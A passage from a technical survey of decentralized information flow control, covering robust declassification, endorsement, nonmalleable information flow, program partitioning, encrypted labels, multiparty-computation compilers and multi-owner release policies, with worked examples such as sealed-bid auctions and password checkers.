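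Alice's bid has the label {A → au; I}, where I stands for the integrity policy A ← au ⊓ B ← au. The symbol ⊓ here means that both guarantees hold, so Alice and Bob each accept that only the auctioneer has influenced the bid. The program declassifies the bid to {⊥ → ⊥; I}. Everyone acts for the principal ⊥, so everyone can read the result. The decision to declassify depends only on the counter that records which auction is under way, and the counter also has integrity I. Both constraints therefore reduce to

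{A → au; I} ⊑ {⊥ → ⊥ ⊔ A → au ⊔ B → au; I}.

The integrity parts are identical, and Alice's policy A → au appears on both sides, so the check succeeds.

Suppose instead that Bob could decide when bidding closes. Alice would then have to count him among those who may have influenced the decision, and its integrity would be A ← au, B ⊓ B ← au. The confidentiality part of the right-hand side would become

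⊥ → ⊥ ⊔ A → au, B ⊔ B → au.

In Alice's view, Bob can read data with this label, because her policy now lists him and she disregards his policy, but he can't read data labeled A → au. The right-hand side is therefore too permissive, and the compiler rejects the program.

The check does not constrain the auctioneer, who can read Alice's bid from the start and so learns nothing new when the program releases it. The auctioneer could open the bid early as a favor to Bob without violating the condition. Chong and Myers therefore say that Alice has this assurance only if the auctioneer is trusted.

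They proved that any program in a small language that passes these checks is robust against all attackers, and they added the checks to Jif. Some Jif labels are unknown until the program runs. If the compiler has no bound on such a label, it has to assume that anyone could have influenced the data, so it allows no declassification.

### What this means for an agent's boundary

Robustness limits owners as well as attackers. Chong and Myers point out that it prevents an owner from authorizing a release that isn't robust. The 1997 rule, by contrast, lets owners release their own data for any reason, even when someone else has influenced the decision.

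The same problem arises for an agent that has the sole right to open its boundary. That right gives little protection if those who stand to learn something can choose when the boundary opens or substitute what passes through, and they can do this without breaking in. In the embargo example, the false request time reaches the service by the normal route, so it would not count as infiltration under the definition in the LessWrong essay on membranes, but it still determines what gets out. To prevent this, the agent has to track who influenced each decision to disclose, as well as who made it.

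### Endorsement and qualified robustness

Robustness in this strict form rules out many reasonable programs. Suppose a customer pays a fee and then chooses one of two confidential files to download. The customer's choice determines which file the program declassifies, so the program isn't robust, even though the seller is willing to release either file. The auction has the same problem. Alice influences her own bid, but its label attributes it to the auctioneer alone. Bob can accept this because the amount she bids doesn't affect the auction's security.

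In both cases, the program has to endorse an input, that is, raise its integrity. Myers and colleagues call the resulting guarantee qualified robustness, meaning that attackers may influence a release only through values that the program explicitly endorses. They define it by supposing that an endorsement can return any value, then applying the earlier definition of robustness to the program's possible behaviors.

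An endorsed value may come from an attacker, but the decision to endorse it may not. Otherwise an attacker could cause the program to endorse a value that sets off a declassification later on. In Chong and Myers's version, anyone whom an endorsement removes from the set of writers, in any principal's view, must have had no influence on the decision to endorse. The compiler checks that

L<sub>from</sub> ⊓ writersOnly(pc) ⊑ L<sub>to</sub>,

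where writersOnly keeps the integrity part of a label and drops the rest. Anyone who may have influenced both the data and the decision must therefore remain on record as a writer.

Endorsement lets the embargoed service accept request times from outsiders. The service can check each time and endorse it only if it is in the past. The requester can then ask for the data as it stood at any earlier moment, but can't get data before its embargo ends.

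Askarov and Myers found two faults in earlier definitions of robustness. Treating an endorsed value as arbitrary describes what an attacker can do, but not directly how much control this gives them over confidential information. The definitions also count any program that never terminates as robust, even if it leaks secrets while it runs, so they offer no assurance about servers. Askarov and Myers start instead from the attacker's knowledge, defined as the set of initial memories consistent with everything the attacker has observed so far. Each event that shrinks this set is a release, and robustness limits the attacker's influence over releases, including those in programs that never terminate.

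### Nonmalleable information flow

Qualified robustness does not limit how secret the endorsed data may be. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) showed that attackers can exploit this.

One of their examples is again a password checker, which endorses the user's guess, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the answer. Suppose the programmer labels the guess as secret, as a precaution. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can then pass the stored password to the checker as the guess. The labels prevent that code from revealing the password but let it move the password from one secret variable to another. The attacker logs in without learning the password, and the program passes all the earlier checks.

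Bob can use the same trick in a sealed-bid auction. Alice submits a bid labeled so that nobody can read it unless both she and Bob agree to release it. The auctioneer endorses the bid and broadcasts it, still under that label. Bob can't read the bid, but he can compute with it, just as WebTax could compute with tax figures that the firm wasn't allowed to read. He sets his own bid to Alice's plus one and submits it. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid too, then declassifies both, and Bob always wins.

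Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable if someone can turn an encrypted message into the encryption of a related message. Bob does the equivalent with labels. Both attacks work because the program endorses data that its supplier could not have read. Cecchetti and colleagues forbid this with a rule they call transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if its supplier could read it.

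The password checker must then label the guess as readable by the person guessing, which prevents the stored password from being used as a guess. In the auction, Alice's and Bob's bids should each carry only the bidder's own confidentiality policy, and the auctioneer can endorse both. If Bob computed his bid from Alice's, it would also carry her policy. The auctioneer could not endorse it, because Bob cannot read data under that policy.

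Transparent endorsement mirrors robust declassification. Suppose we run the program on all four combinations of two secrets, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, and two attacks, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>. Let public(s, a) be the part of a run that the attacker can see, and trusted(s, a) the part that the attacker isn't supposed to influence. Apart from some uninformative inputs, such as an attack that offers the program a choice between two identical values, the conditions are as follows.

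Robust declassification: if public(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) = public(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>), then public(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>) = public(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>).

Transparent endorsement: if trusted(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) = trusted(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>), then trusted(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) = trusted(s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>).

Untrusted inputs can't control which secrets become public, and secret inputs can't control which attacks affect trusted data.

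In this form, however, robust declassification is provable only for programs that never endorse, and transparent endorsement only for programs that never declassify. Nonmalleable information flow combines the two for programs that do both. It compares runs only as long as their earlier declassifications or endorsements produced the same values, since data that a program has already released or endorsed may properly influence what it does next. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that every program accepted by their type system has this property, and implemented the rules in a Haskell library. Their system assumes that delegations between principals stay fixed, so it does not address the attacks through delegation that later authors studied.

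The symmetry was somewhat surprising, given earlier work. Myers and colleagues had asked why declassification and endorsement needed such different treatment if confidentiality and integrity are mirror images. They suggested that both operations need the same protection because both are privileged, but they called the question unsettled. Zdancewic concluded from work with Peng Li that confidentiality and integrity should not be treated as pure duals. The 2017 result restores the symmetry for declassification and endorsement, but it doesn't address another objection reported by Myers and colleagues, that treating integrity as a strict dual of confidentiality gives a very weak notion of integrity.

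*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that a program can safely declassify or endorse data only if everyone who can influence the data can also read it. It calls a label that fails this test compromised.

### Leaks through whether a program continues

Most of these guarantees ignore what an observer can learn from whether a program gets stuck. Cecchetti's example is a phone app that shows nearby attractions on a map. The app's server is allowed to learn the user's region but not their exact location. Labels can stop the supplier's code from sending the location, but the code could loop forever whenever the user is in a certain place, and the server might detect that the app has stopped communicating.

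A strict ban on such leaks would severely limit ordinary loops. It would also forbid this app, because the app might hang where the phone signal is poor and so reveal a little about the user's location. A user might reasonably accept that leak, since the supplier doesn't control it. Cecchetti therefore lets programs declassify the fact that they have passed a given point, subject to the same protection against steering as any other release. A compiler can work out where these declassifications must go, or establish that no safe placement exists. Cecchetti checked all the theorems with the Rocq proof assistant and knows of no earlier machine-checked proofs of robust declassification or nonmalleable information flow.

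## 2001–2021: enforcement without a machine that everyone trusts

In the original model, anyone can own a policy, but everyone has to trust the same machine to enforce it. This machine, which Myers and Liskov call the trusted execution platform, includes the hardware, the operating system, the mechanism that identifies users, and the compiler that checks the labels. (They would have preferred not to trust the compiler, and suggest that a verifier could check its output instead.) A subverted platform may not enforce any of the labels, so the firm's database would not be safe on Bob's computer.

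To avoid relying on a machine that everyone trusts, later researchers divided programs among several machines, encrypted labeled data, or replaced the shared machine with a cryptographic protocol.

### Dividing a program among machines

In 2001, Zdancewic, Zheng and colleagues introduced secure program partitioning in *Untrusted Hosts and Confidentiality*. Their compiler, Jif/split, takes a single Jif program and divides it into pieces that run on different machines, or hosts. Each principal first signs a declaration of how far it trusts each host. These declarations give every host h two labels. C<sub>h</sub> limits how confidential the data sent to h may be, and I<sub>h</sub> lists the principals who trust data that comes from h. The program may store a variable with label L on h only if

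C(L) ⊑ C<sub>h</sub> and I<sub>h</sub> ⊑ I(L),

where C(L) and I(L) are the confidentiality and integrity parts of L. In other words, every owner of the data must trust h to keep it secret, and everyone who relies on the data must trust h not to corrupt it. A similar rule applies to each statement in the program, based on the data it reads and writes.

If an attacker takes over a host, only the principals who trusted that host are at risk. However, compromised hosts can pool what they have. Data labeled {Alice: ; Bob: } is safe if only Alice's machine is compromised, but not if Bob's is too.

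In the tax example, WebTax's intermediate results carry both Bob's policy and the firm's, so under this rule neither party's machine may hold them. Even with partitioning, Bob and the firm need a third machine that both trust with their secrets.

### A partitioned program: oblivious transfer

Zdancewic and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called oblivious transfer. Alice has two secret values, and Bob may have one of them, but Alice must not learn which one he chose. They consider four hosts:

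| Host | Who trusts it with secrets | Who trusts the data it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A (Alice's machine) | Alice | Alice |
| B (Bob's machine) | Bob | Bob |
| T | Alice and Bob | Alice |
| S | Alice and Bob | nobody |

The obvious program reads Bob's choice and then fetches the corresponding value. If the values are on Alice's machine, she can learn Bob's choice by seeing which one the program requests. Zdancewic and colleagues call this a read channel. Given only A and B, the compiler finds no safe way to divide the program, and its error message points to the read channel. Adding T solves the problem because the program can store both values there. S cannot store the originals, since Alice doesn't trust it to leave them intact, but the programmer can have the program copy both values to S before reading Bob's choice.

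Suppose T is available and Alice prefers to keep the originals on her own machine. The compiler then produces a program that runs like this:

1. T gives control to B, along with a token that B can use once to return control.
2. B sends Bob's choice to T and uses up the token.
3. T gives control to A with a second token.
4. A checks whether Bob has already had a value. If he hasn't, A records the request and sends both values to T.
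5. T picks the value Bob chose and declassifies it for him.

The tokens stop Bob from running the steps out of order to cheat. If B could call the code on A directly, Bob might start two requests at once, before A had recorded either, and get both values. A and T ignore such calls from B because Alice does not trust B.

The release needs Alice's authority, so the compiler also requires her to trust the steps that lead up to it. Bob's choice helps determine which value the program releases, and Alice has no reason to trust that choice. She therefore has to endorse it, which amounts to agreeing to accept either choice.

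For a hundred transfers on three PCs, the partitioned program took 0.33 seconds and sent 1,002 messages. A handwritten version took 0.28 seconds and sent 800. The researchers also tested a tax service, with a client's trading records on a stockbroker's machine, the client's account on a bank's machine, and a tax preparer's program on a third. The partitioned version took 0.58 seconds, about twice as long as the handwritten one. Labels and other security annotations made up 11–25% of the source text in their test programs. The researchers had studied the compiler's output to learn how to write the handwritten programs securely. In the oblivious transfer program, for example, they had to protect Alice's code against the double request.

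Each participant still has to trust the hardware, operating system and run-time software of the hosts it names, as well as the compiler. Nobody has to trust a central machine to divide the program, because each host can generate its own piece. The hosts include a hash of the program and the trust declarations in their messages, so they can detect a host working from a different version. Jif/split does not address leaks through timing or through whether a program terminates, and a bad host can stop the program.

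### Turning labels into encryption

Jif/split lets a host hold data only if the data's owners trust that host. But people often have to send data over a network or store it in a database that none of them trusts. *A Cryptographic Decentralized Label Model* (Vaughan and Zdancewic, 2007) presents a small language in which a program can seal a value in a package before sending it out. The programmer specifies a label, and the language manages the cryptographic keys.

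Their policies have the form o : r ! w, where o is the owner, r the readers and w the writers. To create a package with this policy, the program generates two new key pairs, one for reading and one for writing. It encrypts the value so that only the private reading key can decrypt it, and signs the result with the private writing key. It then attaches the private reading key, encrypted separately for the owner and each reader, and the private writing key, encrypted separately for the owner and each writer. Finally, the owner signs the policy and its keys so that no one else can attach a false policy in the owner's name.

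If a label has several policies, the program encrypts the value once for each, one layer inside another. A reader has to decrypt every layer, just as a reader in the original model needs every owner's permission.

Vaughan and Zdancewic prove two main results. The first is noninterference within the language. If two runs of a program start with memories that an observer can't tell apart, and both finish, the observer can't tell the final memories apart either. Packages that the observer has no authority to open count as indistinguishable, so a program can send them anywhere without violating noninterference. The second result is that a Dolev-Yao attacker outside the language can't determine the contents of a package without the keys that its label requires. Such an attacker can collect messages, take them apart and build new ones with any keys it holds, but it can't break the encryption.

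Encryption changes the meaning of some labels, though. Consider

{Alice: Alice, Charlie; Bob: Bob, Charlie}.

In Myers and Liskov's model, only Charlie can read this data, because only he is on both lists. With layered encryption, Alice can open one layer and Bob the other, so the two can read it together without Charlie. In the original model, they could have done much the same by each declassifying the data first, but the system would have treated that as a release by two owners. Vaughan and Zdancewic considered splitting a single key among the parties to restore the original meaning, but the methods they knew of would have exposed one key of the pair.

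Their model also omits the acts-for relation. If Alice acts for Bob, the simplest implementation gives her Bob's private key, but then Bob can't take the power back or grant her only part of it. Compiling a program requires the keys of every owner whose policies appear in it, so the owners must then trust a common compiler or find some way to cooperate.

A more serious limitation is that a program has to open a package to compute with its contents. WebTax could store Bob's figures in encrypted form, but it couldn't calculate his tax without his key. In 2007, Vaughan and Zdancewic called efficient encryption that supports both addition and multiplication an open problem. Two years later, Craig Gentry described the first plausible scheme for arbitrary computation on encrypted data. Packages can't replace declassification either. A password checker has to tell the user in plain form whether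 a guess was right, so it can't seal the answer in a package.

### When no single machine qualifies

Secure multiparty computation uses cryptographic protocols to let several parties compute with secrets that none of them may see in full, without a machine that they all trust. The parties' own machines exchange messages that reveal nothing about the inputs beyond what the result itself reveals. But choosing and combining these protocols correctly takes expertise that most programmers lack.

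Acay, Recto and colleagues (2021), in *Viaduct*, describe a compiler that makes the choice from the labels. It works out the least authority that each step of a program requires, and also assigns a label to every available protocol, based on what an attacker would have to control to defeat it. A protocol P can carry out a step that requires label ℓ only if

L(P) ⇒ ℓ,

where L(P) is the protocol's label and ⇒ means "acts for". The compiler then picks the cheapest combination of protocols that meets this condition throughout the program.

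Its simplest options are to run a step on one host, or to repeat it on several hosts and compare the results. Repetition makes the result harder to corrupt, but lets all of those hosts see the data. With a commitment, one host keeps a value secret and gives another host a hash of it, so the first host can't change the value later. A zero-knowledge proof also lets the first host prove the result of a calculation on its secret without revealing anything else about the secret.

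In one of Acay and colleagues' examples, Bob picks a secret number and Alice has five guesses. Neither trusts the other's machine. The compiler has Bob's machine commit to the number and then send a zero-knowledge proof with each answer. Alice can check that Bob answered truthfully, and she learns only whether each guess was right.

In another example, Alice and Bob want to know which of them had the higher minimum wealth over time, without revealing any amounts. Each machine finds its owner's lowest figure by itself. The comparison uses both secrets, so it requires the combined authority of both parties, written A ∧ B, which neither machine has alone. The compiler assigns the comparison to multiparty computation and everything else to ordinary code.

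That choice depends on how far Alice and Bob trust each other's machines. The protocol the compiler uses is secure against semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages. Alice and Bob each trust the other's machine to run the program correctly, though not to keep secrets. If they withdraw this trust, the protocol's label drops from A ∧ B to A ∨ B, so either party alone could defeat it. The compiler would then need a protocol secure against malicious parties, who may deviate from the rules. Acay and colleagues give the label for such a protocol, but their prototype could not run one, so it could compute on joint secrets only when the parties trusted each other's machines to follow the protocol. Otherwise, it offered commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which work on one party's secrets at a time.

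Viaduct also enforces nonmalleable information flow, which affects where code may run. For example, a server might release a secret to anyone who guesses its password. If the programmer treated the comparison as untrusted, the compiler could place it on the client's machine, and the client could falsely claim to have guessed correctly. The rules force the programmer to endorse the guess instead, which keeps the comparison on the server.

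Acay and colleagues tested 12 programs of 16 to 174 lines, each of which needed 3 to 12 label annotations. Choosing the protocols took less than three seconds for ten programs and 29 seconds for the slowest. The table gives running times in seconds on a local network for six programs that need multiparty computation. The first column is for the faster of two versions that use multiparty computation for the whole calculation, and the last is for the researchers' own translation of Viaduct's output into direct calls to the same cryptographic library.

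| Program | All in multiparty computation | Compiled by Viaduct | Translated by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was richer at their poorest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Market concentration index | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Biometric matching | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Median of two lists | 11.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Two-round bidding | 17.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 44.4 | 17.7 | 1.2 |

The median program improved most because the compiler could safely move much of its work out of multiparty computation. Clustering was slow because Viaduct ran a separate computation for each of the eight outputs and repeated the steps they shared. *An Array Intermediate Language for Mixed Cryptography* (2024) introduced an internal representation for the compiler, designed to generate more efficient code for interactive programs that mix several kinds of cryptography.

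In 2021 Acay and colleagues stated a theorem that the compiler's output is as secure as the source program, which they expected to hold but had not proved. Their threat model assumes that attackers can halt the program at any point but cannot measure time.

### Writing real programs in Jif

All three methods start from a program with correct labels. Askarov and Sabelfeld (2005), in *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols*, tested how hard such a program is to write. They used Jif to implement mental poker, a card game played over a network without a trusted dealer. The players shuffle the deck together in encrypted form, and after the game they reveal their keys and shuffles so that each can check for cheating. As far as the researchers knew, their implementation was the largest program anyone had written in a language with security labels.

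The researchers first wrote the game in Java, partly because Jif programs were hard to debug, and then converted it to Jif. This took several rounds of rewriting, since a label on one variable forced changes in every method that used it. They had to write code to relabel arrays one element at a time. Jif also required them to handle every possible run-time error, because an error can reveal a secret. If a program divides by a secret number, a crash shows that the number was zero. The Java version had potential leaks of this kind that they had not noticed.

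The main class of the finished program declassifies data at 14 points. Two release information that is public anyway, such as a player's public key. Eight release signatures, encrypted cards and other data that the protocol sends out, and are safe if the cryptography is. One reveals whether a card was decrypted successfully. The other three release a player's secret key and shuffle at the end of the game. A reviewer checking whether the program leaks a player's cards can concentrate on these 14 points instead of reading all the code.

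The last three were the hardest, because they are safe only after the game ends, and a Jif label specifies who may release data but not when. Askarov and Sabelfeld added a flag, called a seal, that the program opens when it releases the keys. Any attempt to continue playing after that causes an error. The seal is mostly ordinary programming, and Askarov and Sabelfeld concluded that languages like Jif need a way to express rules about timing.

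They also found a hole in Jif itself. Jif programs can call ordinary Java libraries, which have no labels, so someone has to write a labeled description of each library method. The compiler trusts these descriptions. The description supplied with Jif for a standard array-copying method did not include the fact that the method changes the destination array, so a program could use the method to copy a secret array into a public one without declassification.

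Other programmers used Jif to write the e-mail client JPmail and the electronic voting system Civitas. These projects show that substantial programs can be written in Jif, but the poker game suggests that much of the effort goes into fitting ordinary code to the labels.

### What an agent can enforce alone

An agent that controls a reliable machine can enforce part of its boundary by itself. It can decide what leaves the machine and encrypt it for particular readers. It can refuse data that lacks a valid signature or proof, as Alice does in the guessing game, without trusting the sender's machine. It can also run the code that holds its authority only on its own machine, so nobody else's machine can declassify its data.

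Once another party can read the data in plain form, the agent depends on that party's machine to enforce the label. Bob's computer can copy his finished tax form to anyone, whatever its label. Jif/split makes this dependence explicit by requiring an owner to name the hosts it trusts before its data can be sent to them.

Computing on joint secrets falls between these cases. If the protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties, the agent depends on every other machine to follow the protocol. Under Acay and colleagues' labels, a protocol secure against malicious parties protects its inputs and result as long as at least one participant's machine is sound, and that machine can be the agent's own. Such a protocol still can't hide what the result reveals about the inputs.

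An agent also cannot make others keep taking part. Sheff, van Renesse and Myers (2014), in *Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust*, extended owned labels to availability, so that an owner can state whom it relies on to keep data accessible. Suppose an agent asks three machines for the same data. If it accepts the first reply, it gets an answer unless all three fail, but any one of them can give it a false answer. Waiting for three identical replies protects it from deception unless all three give the same false answer, but any one machine can then leave it without an answer. Agents may also disagree about which machines are likely to fail. The paper therefore considers a protocol correct only if one participant's misplaced trust cannot harm another whose own assumptions hold.

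## 2005–2012: data with several owners

Multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their secrets, but they still have to decide what to do with the result. The tax form was an easy case because Bob and the firm both wanted Bob to see it. Other owners may disagree about how many of them must approve a release or what it should contain. Myers and Liskov's labels provide two options for the number of approvals and leave the content to whoever writes the code. Between 2005 and 2012, researchers in operating systems and programming languages looked for finer control over both.

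### Two owners or one group

Suppose Alice and Bob are married and keep a joint file about their finances. The original labels give them two ways to own it.

| Label | Who can read the file | Who can publish it |
|---|---|---|
| {Alice: Alice, Bob; Bob: Alice, Bob} | either spouse | only both together |
| {couple: couple}, where Alice and Bob each act for "couple" | either spouse | either spouse alone |

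With separate policies, neither spouse can publish the file alone out of anger, but Alice also can't send it to an accountant while Bob is unreachable. With the couple as owner, she can do both without him. Neither label suits a group that wants something in between, such as a company that lets any two of its three directors release its accounts.

The couple have this choice because they create the file together. When a program computes data from their separate files, the join rule of Myers and Liskov gives the result both spouses' policies. For the couple to own the result as a group instead, both spouses would have to put their inputs under the couple's name beforehand or approve the change afterward.

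### Tags and capabilities

Asbestos, HiStar and Flume brought owned labels into operating systems. They track information by process, or running program, instead of by variable. Their labels consist of tags instead of the names of owners and readers. Tags are arbitrary numbers that programs create as needed, and a process that reads tagged data takes on the tag. The power to remove a tag is a capability, a permission that one process can pass to another.

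In Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues' *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (2005), any process can create a tag. It can then declassify data carrying that tag and grant this right to other processes. Efstathopoulos and colleagues argue that granting the right doesn't fundamentally change where information can go, because a process with the right could already declassify the data and forward it.

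HiStar has no superuser, the all-powerful account that most operating systems reserve for an administrator. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues explain in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2011) that owning one tag gives a process no power over data labeled with any other tag. Their example is a virus scanner of more than 40,000 lines that has to read all of a user's files. Once the scanner takes on the user's tag to read them, it can't send anything to the network. A separate program of 110 lines owns the tag and reports the scanner's findings to the user. To keep the files private, the user has to trust that short program and the core of the operating system, but not the scanner.

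*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes Flume, which runs on Linux and gives each tag t two capabilities. A process with t+ can add the tag to its label and so read data tagged t, and a process with t− can remove the tag and so release the data. Bob might create a tag b, give b+ to everyone and give b− only to one program he trusts. Any program could then compute with his data, but it would need the trusted program's help to send the data out of the system, for example to a web browser. If Bob also restricts b+, he controls which programs can read the data. This resembles the distinction between readers and owners in the original labels, although the readers here are programs.

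If data carries both Alice's tag and Bob's, releasing it requires separate consent for each tag. If Bob instead gives Alice a copy of b−, either of them can release his data without the other. Tags therefore allow much the same two arrangements as before, with a shared capability replacing the group.

### Consent as a formula

In *Disjunction Category Labels* (2011), Stefan, Russo and colleagues use the label itself to specify whether owners can act alone or must act together. Their labels have the form ⟨S, I⟩, where S and I are logical formulas over principals, without negation. S specifies whose consent is necessary to observe the data, and I specifies who may have created or changed it. For data owned by Alice and Bob, S is Alice ∨ Bob ("Alice or Bob") if either spouse can consent alone, and Alice ∧ Bob ("Alice and Bob") if both must consent.

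Data with the label ⟨S<sub>1</sub>, I<sub>1</sub>⟩ may flow to a place with the label ⟨S<sub>2</sub>, I<sub>2</sub>⟩ if and only if

S<sub>2</sub> ⟹ S<sub>1</sub> and I<sub>1</sub> ⟹ I<sub>2</sub>.

The condition on S means that any set of principals who can observe the data after the move could also have observed it before. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

⟨S<sub>1</sub> ∧ S<sub>2</sub>, I<sub>1</sub> ∨ I<sub>2</sub>⟩.

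WebTax's intermediate results get the secrecy formula Bob ∧ Preparer and the integrity formula Bob ∨ Preparer. The integrity formula records that the results came from Bob or Preparer, whereas under Myers's integrity rules nobody would vouch for them.

A program that runs with the privileges P may release data from S<sub>1</sub> to S<sub>2</sub> if

P ∧ S<sub>2</sub> ⟹ S<sub>1</sub>.

With the privilege Preparer, WebTax can change Bob ∧ Preparer to Bob, just as it could remove the firm's policy in the original model. Releasing data in stages also doesn't reduce the total consent required. Suppose a program with privileges P<sub>1</sub> relabels data from S to S′, and another with privileges P<sub>2</sub> then publishes it. The rule requires P<sub>1</sub> ∧ S′ ⟹ S for the relabeling and P<sub>2</sub> ⟹ S′ for the publication. Together these give P<sub>1</sub> ∧ P<sub>2</sub> ⟹ S, so the two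 programs' combined privileges were enough to publish the data in one step.

Formulas can also express the directors' rule. If the directors are A, B and C, then "any two of the three" is

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ C) ∧ (B ∨ C).

Each clause names a pair of directors, at least one of whom must consent. If A and B consent, A satisfies the first two clauses and B satisfies the last. If only A consents, the clause B ∨ C is not satisfied. A can still relabel the accounts to B ∨ C in advance, because A ∧ (B ∨ C) implies the whole formula. Either B or C can then complete the release.

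The same method works for any threshold. To require consent from k of n owners, the formula needs a clause for every set of n − k + 1 owners. If fewer than k consent, at least n − k + 1 have not, so some clause contains only owners who haven't consented. The number of clauses grows quickly, from 3 for two of three owners to 126 for five of nine.

Myers and Liskov's labels can do this with additional principals. The directors could create a principal AB that A and B can each act for, create AC and BC in the same way, and use the label {AB: ; AC: ; BC: }. A's authority removes the policies of AB and AC, and either B's or C's authority removes the remaining one. Stefan and colleagues count this kind of construction as external to the label because it relies on a shared hierarchy of principals, which their formulas don't need.

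### Readers who can also release

The drawback of the formulas is that S controls both reading and release. If the couple's file has the formula Alice ∨ Bob, Bob can both read and publish it without Alice. The original label {Alice: Alice, Bob} lets him read it but reserves its release for Alice. No formula over the two spouses has that effect. The formula Alice would keep Bob from reading the file, and Alice ∧ Bob would keep either of them from reading it without the other. The directors face the same problem. No director can read the accounts alone, but any two who can read them can also publish them.

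Stefan and colleagues acknowledge that their system requires a workaround, based on what they call clearance, for a policy with a single owner and many readers. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) shows how clearance works in a system for reviewing conference papers. Each running program has a current label, which rises as the program reads secret data, and a clearance, which the label may not exceed. A program working for a reviewer named Clarice can normally fetch any review. If she has a conflict of interest with a paper, the system sets the program's clearance too low to fetch that paper's reviews. It also labels her output channel so that all reviews except the conflicting ones can reach her.

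So Clarice can read reviews without gaining the power to declassify them. But her permission to read a review is no longer part of its label and instead depends on code that sets clearances and channel labels correctly. If a review moves to another system, that system needs its own way to determine who may read it.

For the directors, the older labels with additional principals actually work better. Under

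{AB: A, B, C; AC: A, B, C; BC: A, B, C},

each director can read the accounts alone, but it takes two of them to publish.

### What exactly an owner agrees to

Even when the right people consent, they may not know what they are consenting to. Stefan and colleagues illustrate this with a login system. A login program L handles the password that a user types, and a separate service, acting for the user U, checks it. The two do not trust each other. The stored password data has the secrecy formula U ∧ L, so the service can't use it by itself to test guesses. Releasing the yes-or-no answer therefore also needs both parties' consent.

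If L simply agreed to release the answer, a malicious service could compare the typed password with its own guess instead of the stored password, and L would have approved revealing whether that guess was right. Stefan and colleagues prevent this by having each party supply a small routine that uses its privilege only in a fixed exchange. If the password is correct, the login program receives the user's privileges, but the service never learns the outcome.

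That design protects one particular exchange. *Decentralized Delimited Release* (Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2011) gives a more general method. Each owner lists the expressions it will release and the level it will release them to. Observers at that level may learn only what every owner allows. One motivating case is two web services, such as Gmail and Facebook, that agree to exchange address books as long as each provides its share.

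To define this precisely, think of a memory as one assignment of values to all of a program's variables. For a given observer, each owner p has a policy I<sub>p</sub>, the set of pairs of memories that the observer must not be able to tell apart. When p lists a set of expressions E<sub>p</sub>, its policy shrinks to

I<sub>p</sub> ∩ Ind(E<sub>p</sub>),

where Ind(E<sub>p</sub>) is the set of pairs that agree on every expression in E<sub>p</sub>. The observer may now distinguish memories on which a listed expression differs. The combined policy is the union of these sets over all owners, because two memories must look the same if even one owner requires it. A program is secure if, whenever it starts from two memories in the combined policy and finishes on both, the observer can't tell the results apart.

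Suppose a program has two variables, x and y, and a public observer. Owner p wants to hide x but doesn't mind releasing y, while owner q wants to hide both. Then p agrees to release x, and q agrees to release x + y. Now p has nothing left to hide, but q still requires memories with the same sum, such as x = 3, y = 7 and x = 4, y = 6, to look the same to the observer. The combined policy therefore lets the observer learn only x + y. The program may not publish x, even though p has agreed to release it, because q's policy covers x too.

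Another example involves laundering. This time p and q both hide x and y, and a third variable, z, is public. Owner p lists only x + y, while q lists x and y separately. The program

z := x + y

is secure. But consider

x := y; z := x + y.

Its last step is exactly the expression that p listed, yet the program publishes twice the value of y. Suppose it starts once with x = 1 and y = 1, and once with x = 0 and y = 2. The sum is 2 both times, so the observer shouldn't be able to tell the two runs apart. The program sets z to 2 the first time and 4 the second, so it violates the definition.

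Jif would not catch this if the code held both owners' authority, because Jif checks who authorizes a release, not what it contains. Magazinius and colleagues point out that Jif's rules don't distinguish a program that reveals whether a password matched from one that reveals the password. They also object that Jif has no soundness argument for its treatment of labels.

The complaint about passwords seems fair. The complaint about soundness applies to the full Jif language. For smaller languages based on decentralized labels, Chong and Myers had proved robustness, and Tse and Zdancewic had studied noninterference in 2004. But p could not use either result to detect that a program had published 2y instead of x + y.

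### Checking the lists while a program runs

Magazinius and colleagues enforce their definition with a runtime monitor. Before the program releases the value of an expression, the monitor checks that every owner with a policy on the data has listed that expression, and that its value is the same as when the program started. In the laundering example, copying y into x changes the sum unless the two were already equal, so the monitor stops the program. The security definition compares only runs that finish, so it doesn't count what an observer might learn from such a stop.

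The monitor is stricter than the definition. If p owns x and lists it, and q owns y and lists it, the two have agreed to release both values, so the definition allows a program to publish x + y. The monitor blocks this release because neither owner listed that expression. It compares expressions by how they are written, so owners have to foresee the form of a computation as well as its result.

The researchers built a prototype for a small part of JavaScript, intended for web pages that combine services from several companies. In one scenario, an online store gives customers a discount for recommending it to friends on a social network. The network doesn't want to reveal exactly how many friends a user contacted, so the agreed discount formula uses only a coarse measure of that number. If the store's code copies the exact number, the copy still carries the network's label. In the other scenario,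 two social networks merge a user's contact lists, and each has to list the merged result as something it will release to the other. If malicious code first replaces one of the lists with some other secret, the monitor detects that the value has changed. In earlier work, adding checks to JavaScript in this way made programs take 2 to 10 times as long to run.

### When another owner releases more

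Lists of expressions limit each release, but an observer can combine several releases. Suppose p owns x = 3 and q owns y = 7, and both agree to publish x + y = 10. The public can't work out either number from the sum alone. If p later publishes x, which belongs to p alone, anyone can subtract 3 from 10 to get y = 7. q never agreed to publish y, and p didn't need q's consent to publish x.

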